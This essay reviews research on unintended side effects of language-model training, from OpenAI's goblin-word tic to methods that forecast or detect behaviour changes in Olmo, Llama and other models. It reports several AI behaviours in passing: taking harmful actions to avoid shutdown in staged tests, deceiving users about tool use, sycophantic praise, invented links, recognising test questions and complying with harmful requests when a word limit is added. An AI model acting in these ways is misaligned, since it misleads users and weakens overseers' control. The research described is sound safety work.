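The habit of mentioning goblins took much longer to find because a single mention in an answer is easy to ignore. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, and OpenAI looked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included in the search. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. Nobody was very alarmed until GPT-5.4, when use of the words jumped again.

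This time OpenAI compared ChatGPT's optional personalities. The "Nerdy" one produced 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. This was partly due to its standing instructions to use playful language and appreciate the world's strangeness. To look for a cause in training, OpenAI compared pairs of answers to the same task, one with a creature word and one without. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style was higher for the answers with creature words.

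OpenAI applied that reward only to answers written under the Nerdy instructions. But as training went on, mentions of goblins and gremlins also became more common without those instructions, and by nearly the same proportion. The absolute increases could still be very different. For example, both rates would triple if mentions per 10,000 answers rose from 100 to 300 with the instructions and from 1 to 3 without them. Training could produce this pattern by raising a word's raw score equally in both settings, because adding 1.1 to the score roughly triples the word's probability wherever it is rare.

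The habit then had a way to reach later models. In OpenAI's account, the loop works like this:

1. The reward gives high scores to playful answers.
2. Some of those answers contain a distinctive word, such as "goblin".
3. Reinforcement learning makes answers with that word more common.
4. Developers use some of the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. Training on these examples makes the word more common still.

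For the word to spread, something in each round has to favour it, because a model that imitates its predecessor perfectly will mention goblins just as often. Suppose that 1 per cent of answers contain the word, and that these answers are twice as likely as others to end up among the training examples. If each new model reproduces the rate in its examples, the share rises to about 2 per cent after one round, 4 after two and 7.5 after three. A preference too weak to notice in one model could therefore become obvious a few versions later. OpenAI has not published figures showing how strong this effect was in practice.

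GPT-5.5 provides some evidence for the loop. OpenAI never released it with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. A search of its fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin", as well as mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. However, GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone identified the faulty reward, so the increase may have come from that reward as well as from the recycled text.

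OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so the company relied on an instruction in Codex, its programming tool. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which forbids the model to mention goblins, pigeons "or other animals or creatures" unless they are clearly relevant. Goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 fell after the Nerdy personality was withdrawn, but this doesn't show any effect of training. The personality had produced two-thirds of the mentions, so withdrawing it would have reduced them even if the weights had stayed the same.

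The cause is better established here than in the other two cases. OpenAI found a reward that favoured the words, saw the habit grow during training both with and without the Nerdy instructions, and found the words again in the next model's data. But it doesn't report a second training run without the reward. Only such a run would rule out the possibility that another part of training raised both rates by encouraging a playful style everywhere.

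### Changing the training to test a cause

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has come closer to such a test with agentic misalignment, in which a model takes harmful actions while carrying out a task, for example to avoid being shut down. It saw this behaviour in staged tests, not in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that researchers looked for the cause by running a scaled-down version of the later stages of training on a smaller model, concentrating on the data meant to make it behave well. The harmful behaviour became only slightly less common, and the improvement soon stopped.

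A longer account by Anthropic describes a gap in that training. Nearly all of Claude 4's exercises in avoiding harm were conversations in which the model had no tools. The researchers added tools and more varied standing instructions to these exercises. They kept the users' requests the same, and the tools were of no use in answering them. Training on the altered exercises still substantially reduced agentic misalignment. This is better evidence about cause than a search through old data, because the researchers changed the training and then measured the result. However, it doesn't separate the effect of the tools from that of the more varied instructions.

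### The limits of developers' own reports

None of the accounts of ChatGPT has a control group, because the company replaces one version with another for nearly everyone, while users, their questions and the standing instructions also change. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured the rates of 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour at OpenAI in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, covering four releases of the GPT-5 series. The typical rate varied more during the life of a single release than between releases. The difference between releases was larger only for the behaviours that varied most. A moderate rise after an update may therefore have nothing to do with the weights. Large, lasting changes, such as the June version's refusal to show its working, are safer to attribute to the update, and programmers could confirm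 that one by giving both versions the same prompts.

The companies also investigate themselves. OpenAI chose which measurements of the word "goblin" to publish, and it reported percentage increases without giving the original frequency. Outsiders can't rerun the training, inspect the rewards or search the fine-tuning data. They may also have little time to test the old model, since Narayanan and Kapoor noted in 2023 that OpenAI kept its dated versions available for only a few months. Readers therefore have to take the companies' explanations largely on trust, though that is no reason to think they are false, and OpenAI's accounts are frank about its mistakes.

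The published cases are a poor guide to how often side effects occur. Goblins attracted attention because the word is odd. If the same reward had favoured "however", the change might have gone unnoticed, and even a harmless quirk that is noticed would rarely be worth a public report. Serious changes can also escape notice if the behaviour is rare enough. In an automated count by Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.2 deceived users about its use of tools in 65 of every 100,000 responses, and GPT-5.4 did so in 207. The rate more than tripled, but a GPT-5.4 user would on average have to read almost 500 responses to meet one case, and might not recognise it.

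This selection also makes side effects look more orderly than they may be. The sycophancy matched what the thumbs-up reward encouraged, and the goblins matched what the Nerdy reward encouraged, as one would expect if side effects follow a structure. But a company can explain a side effect only after finding its cause, so if other updates caused scattered changes with no identifiable source, they would be much less likely to lead to a report of this kind. These cases also can't settle whether larger models are more prone to side effects, because OpenAI changed the data, the rewards and the models from one version to the next.

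## Tests of whether side effects can be predicted

OpenAI explained ChatGPT's goblins months after they first appeared, but they may still have been predictable. A side effect is unpredictable only if every method of predicting it would fail, so researchers can test a claim of unpredictability by trying some.

Researchers can forecast a side effect from the training data before training starts, detect it in the changed model without knowing what to look for, or trace it to the examples that caused it. KL divergence on the new task predicts roughly how much a model forgets, and high perplexity can indicate a collapse, but neither shows which behaviours have changed.

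### Forecasting from preference data

Unlike most developers, the research institute Ai2 publishes the data, checkpoints and training recipes for its models, called Olmo. In September 2026, Ai2 described how Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, had used these materials to predict side effects. The main dataset, Dolci, has about 260,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers for direct preference optimization (DPO).

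Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, used a copy of Llama-3.1-8B that could follow instructions but had not yet trained on these pairs. They ran the answers through it and used a sparse autoencoder to record which features became active. To forecast the effect of the whole dataset, they gave each feature a score of +1 on a pair if it was active only in the preferred answer, −1 if it was active only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise, then averaged the scores over all pairs. If a feature for bold headings scored +1 on 30 of 100 pairs and −1 on 10, its average would be 0.2, and they would predict that training makes bold headings more common.

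They averaged these scores over clusters of related features, then trained the model and measured how much each cluster's activity changed in the model's answers. The forecast explained 90 per cent of the variation in these changes. A second forecast, for changes limited to certain kinds of prompt, explained 58 per cent. Many of those kinds of prompt made up only about 0.1 per cent of the data, or 260 pairs.

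This is good evidence against chaos, at least for broad changes. The forecast used only the data and the model's state before training, so whatever it explained must have had a regular cause rather than depending on chance events during training. However, a forecast of averages can't rule out random changes in individual answers.

The test was also fairly easy. The prompts came from Dolci itself, the forecast and the result used the same features, and DPO is supposed to make a model's answers more like the preferred ones. A harder test would use new prompts and have people judge the behaviour.

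The more surprising forecasts concerned narrow topics. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes a cluster of prompts containing pseudo-profound or nonsensical ideas about physics, in which the preferred answers praised the user. After training, the model also praised users for such ideas, although its scores on general tests of sycophancy hardly changed. Another cluster led the model to add links to its answers on sensitive topics, and the links were almost always invented. A third consisted of requests for fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and the fish die. Answers that included the scene were preferred over refusals.

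The number of false alarms is harder to determine, because the 90 per cent figure measures the overall fit, not the share of individual warnings that came true. Goodfire splits the dataset in half and marks an effect as likely noise if its direction differs between the halves. Pure noise would pass that check half the time, so the size of the effect matters too. The researchers also read examples from the clusters.

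### Persona vectors

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a simpler forecast for developers worried about a particular trait, such as sycophancy. Developers compute a persona vector by averaging the model's activations over answers that show the trait and subtracting the average over answers that do not. They then score training data by how far its activations point along that vector.

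For example, suppose the vector has the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$. A training answer whose activations differ from the model's usual ones by $(1, 2)$ scores $0.6 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 2 = 2.2$, so training on it should strengthen the trait. A difference of $(4, -3)$ is larger but scores 0.

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) reports that these scores correlate strongly with how a model's behaviour changes after fine-tuning. But someone has to choose the trait first, so a vector for sycophancy would not have helped OpenAI predict the goblins. *Where do LLM values come from* points out the same limit in a 2026 method by Wang et al., which can predict that a dataset will give a model a favourite animal only if the researcher thinks to ask about animals.

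### Changing the data or the reward

If a forecast has correctly identified the cause of a side effect, removing that cause should prevent the side effect. Bhalla and colleagues first tested this on a side effect they had planted. They rewrote 5 per cent of the instruction examples and 5 per cent of the preference pairs to favour goblins, and the model then mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to a set of standard test questions. Several remedies greatly reduced these mentions.

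Some remedies remove whole examples or single words from the data. Another, reward shaping, changes the reward $r$ for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s(x,y)$$

Here $s$ measures how strongly the answer shows the unwanted behaviour, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

Bhalla and colleagues also studied a side effect that nobody had planted. In some Dolci pairs, the preferred answer helped with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. Preference training made models with 7 to 70 billion weights refuse fewer harmful and harmless requests, so part of the change may have been a general shift towards compliance. Reward shaping was the only remedy that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones.

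They had less success with narrow behaviours. They tried to reduce the praise for bad physics, the invented links, the odd fan fiction and a tendency to recognise test questions. All four became less common on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. Removing the fan fiction from the preference data did not stop the model from learning to write it, perhaps because the earlier instruction data contained a much larger cluster of similar stories.

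The remedies also had side effects. When the researchers tried to reduce one kind of formatting, such as bold text, the model often used fewer emojis and tables as well.

### Tracing a behaviour to its examples

Tracing starts from a behaviour that the model already shows. Xiao and Aranguri compared the instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2 7B with the version after DPO. For each prompt they took the new model's answer $r_1$ and the old model's answer $r_0$, ran both through the old model, and subtracted the average activations:

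$$v_{\text{behaviour}} = \bar a(r_1) - \bar a(r_0)$$

They calculated a similar vector for each training pair by subtracting the rejected answer's activations from the preferred answer's. A pair whose vector points in nearly the same direction as $v_{\text{behaviour}}$ is a likely cause of the change.

They grouped prompts and training pairs by these similarities and read the groups, without deciding in advance what to look for. One group revealed a problem that ordinary safety tests would miss. The new model usually refused harmful requests, but sometimes complied if the user added a harmless instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. On 120 prompts of this kind, 7.63 per cent of the new model's answers were harmful, compared with close to zero for the old model.

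Xiao and Aranguri then removed the most suspicious of the 378,341 training pairs and retrained the model. In other runs they kept those pairs but swapped the preferred and rejected answers. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers.

| How they ranked the pairs | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 30,000 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 4.96 |
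| Overlap of gradients | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 2.51 |
| Overlap of activations | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 1.66 |
| Toxicity ratings by another model | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 3.73 |

Removing 30,000 pairs chosen by the method cut the rate of harmful answers by 63 per cent, and swapping them cut it by 78 per cent. Some of the benefit of swapping may come from weaker training, because swapping 30,000 random pairs also cut the rate by 35 per cent and lowered the score on school mathematics by four points. The three results for random removal differ by 1.5 points, so smaller differences between methods could be due to chance.

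All three methods of choosing pairs did better than chance. Toxicity ratings worked best when only 3,000 pairs could be removed, but using them requires already knowing that the problem involves toxic answers.

Rosser and Lee reported much less success in a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples and tried to find which examples caused seven behaviours, including bold formatting, politically liberal answers and telling users that their feelings are valid. They removed the 10 or 25 per cent of examples that various tracing methods ranked as most responsible, then repeated the training. Except for refusals, this generally worked no better than removing examples at random.

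The methods were of some use. When Rosser and Lee trained a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 harmless conversations, 18.7 per cent of its answers to a standard set of questions were misaligned. Removing the 6,000 examples that a judge model rated worst lowered this to zero, while removing examples at random lowered it only to 13.9 per cent.

They suspect that Olmo had already learned most of the seven behaviours as part of an assistant persona before fine-tuning. Training only on programming problems produced all of them except refusals, though some were weaker. Removing the bold markers from every training answer did not make the model use bold text less often. If they are right, these behaviours are easy to forecast because almost any assistant training will produce them. It would also mean that the behaviours can't be traced to a small set of examples.

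Their experiment used a small sample of Ai2's data and trained only small matrices added to the model. Before fine-tuning, the model also rarely gave usable answers, so some of the apparent new behaviours may just reflect its having learned to hold a conversation. Even so, their results suggest that Xiao and Aranguri's success may not extend to behaviours with less specific causes.

### Comparing internal features before and after

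An outsider often has a model's weights but not the data that changed them. For this situation, Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025) propose MNEME in *REVIVING YOUR MNEME*. The method has five steps:

1. Run the original and changed models on the same 200 million tokens of general text or conversations, and record the activations at one layer.
2. Train a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that describes both models with one shared list of about 100,000 features. It has a separate decoder for each model, which rebuilds that model's activations from the list.
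3. Measure how much each feature contributes to each model's activations. A contribution that falls from 1.0 to 0.2 means that the update has suppressed the feature.
4. Give another language model the texts that activate each feature most strongly, and have it describe what they have in common.
5. Sort the descriptions into broad categories, such as religion or chemistry.

Kassem and colleagues tested MNEME on three kinds of weight update. The first was unlearning, which was meant to remove knowledge useful for building weapons. The second was training on insecure code, which can cause emergent misalignment. The third was fine-tuning that weakens refusals, using either ten examples of total obedience or a large set of ordinary instructions. The table gives the accuracy of MNEME, of guesses by GPT-4o about what each update might affect, and of random choices.

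| Weight update | Effect to find | MNEME | GPT-4o's guess | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning, three models | Lower scores by subject | 92 to 98% | Much lower | 47% |
| Insecure code | Lower scores by subject | 92.2% | 46.2% | 50.0% |
| Insecure code | Harmful behaviour | 68.2% | 27.9% | 49.7% |
| Ten examples of obedience | Harmful behaviour | 82.2% | 37.1% | 48.7% |
| Ordinary instructions | Harmful behaviour | 92.9% | 94.1% | 49.9% |

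These figures come from the detailed results and do not fully match those in the introduction, which are 95 per cent for unlearning, 85 per cent for harmless fine-tuning and 50 per cent for emergent misalignment.

The three results for harmful behaviour contain almost no information about false alarms. Together with the other scores Kassem and colleagues report for these tests, they imply that nearly every case was a real effect, so a method that always predicted an effect would have scored about 100 per cent.

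The result for subjects after training on insecure code has a different weakness. MNEME found 63 per cent of the affected subjects, and 91.5 per cent of its warnings were correct. Its overall accuracy was 92.2 per cent, which implies that only about 18 per cent of the subjects were affected. Always predicting "no change" would therefore have been about 82 per cent accurate, which is a much tougher comparison than random choice.

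Earlier work had described all three kinds of side effect, and the models had only 3 to 8 billion weights. MNEME might still find something new, since it does not need a list of behaviours to check. To test this, one group could make hidden changes to some of a set of models, and another group could use MNEME to work out which models had changed and how.

### Describing differences in plain language

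In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) compare two models using only the text they write. They sort prompts into groups with similar topics and have both models answer them. For each group, GPT-5 reads 20 answers from each model and describes how they differ. For example, one model may give concrete answers where the other leaves blanks.

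A cheaper model then tests the description on new prompts. It receives the description and one answer at a time, with no label showing which model wrote the answer, and rates from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the original model. Pope and colleagues summarise the ratings as an AUC, the chance that a random answer from the original model gets a higher rating than a random answer from the changed model. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

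Two or three of 50 useless descriptions would pass an ordinary 5 per cent significance test by luck. The researchers therefore use a stricter procedure that limits the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted descriptions to 5 per cent. To accept ten of the 50, for example, the tenth-best must have a p-value (the probability of a result at least that good by chance) of at most 0.01.

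The researchers first gave one copy of a model a hidden instruction to adopt a persona, such as a narcissist. They did this for 36 personas, and the pipeline identified the persona in every run, though such an instruction changes behaviour much more obviously than many weight updates do. They then tested the pipeline on three real updates to models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The table gives the average number of accepted descriptions over three runs.

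| Weight update | Questions about personality and values (135 groups) | Unfinished sentences from Wikipedia (50 groups) | Questions about common misconceptions (15 groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Ten ROME edits | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Unlearning *Harry Potter* | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The unlearning was supposed to make Llama2-7B forget only the *Harry Potter* books. It apparently had little effect on the model's expressed values, but it made the model worse at completing sentences about real people and things. The changed model more often left blanks, made factual mistakes or gave vague answers. The effect was mild, with an AUC of at most 0.644.

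The result of 0 out of 135 suggests that the pipeline rarely reports differences that don't exist. But an accepted description only has to help tell the two models apart, so parts of it can be wrong. For example, a description that mentions both blanks and false statements could be accepted because of the blanks alone.

The results also depend on which model does the checking. In a comparison of three checking models, the usual one accepted ten descriptions of the unlearning across all the prompts, while the other two accepted one and two. The other two may have missed a real but weak effect, or some of the ten may have been false positives.

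### Comparison with ordinary tests

Developers need to know whether these methods find more side effects than a broad set of ordinary tests would for the same effort. Standard safety tests also detected the general drop in refusals after training on Dolci, but the forecast had the advantage of coming before training and pointing to particular examples. When scores on a knowledge test define the right answer, as in two of MNEME's results, running that test finds the damage more directly.

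The new methods have a clearer advantage when a side effect depends on an unusual prompt. Few people would write a test about fish dying in a pond, or think of adding a word limit to a harmful request. In another example, from Pope and colleagues' work on model editing, a test that asked for yes-or-no answers about values showed almost no change after ten ROME edits, but the pipeline found that the edited model often drifted to the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union. One of the edits had inserted Tirana, Albania's capital, as a place of death.

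These examples show that ordinary tests miss some side effects, but they don't show how many the new methods miss. A fair comparison would apply both approaches to the same updates with the same budget. It should also include pairs of models trained on the same data in different orders, to show how many of the reported differences come from chance in training.

The pipeline costs about nine US cents per description and needs only the models' answers, so outsiders could use it on deployed systems while both versions are available. With prompts that could elicit flattery, it might have turned OpenAI testers' vague unease about the GPT-4o update into a specific claim to check.
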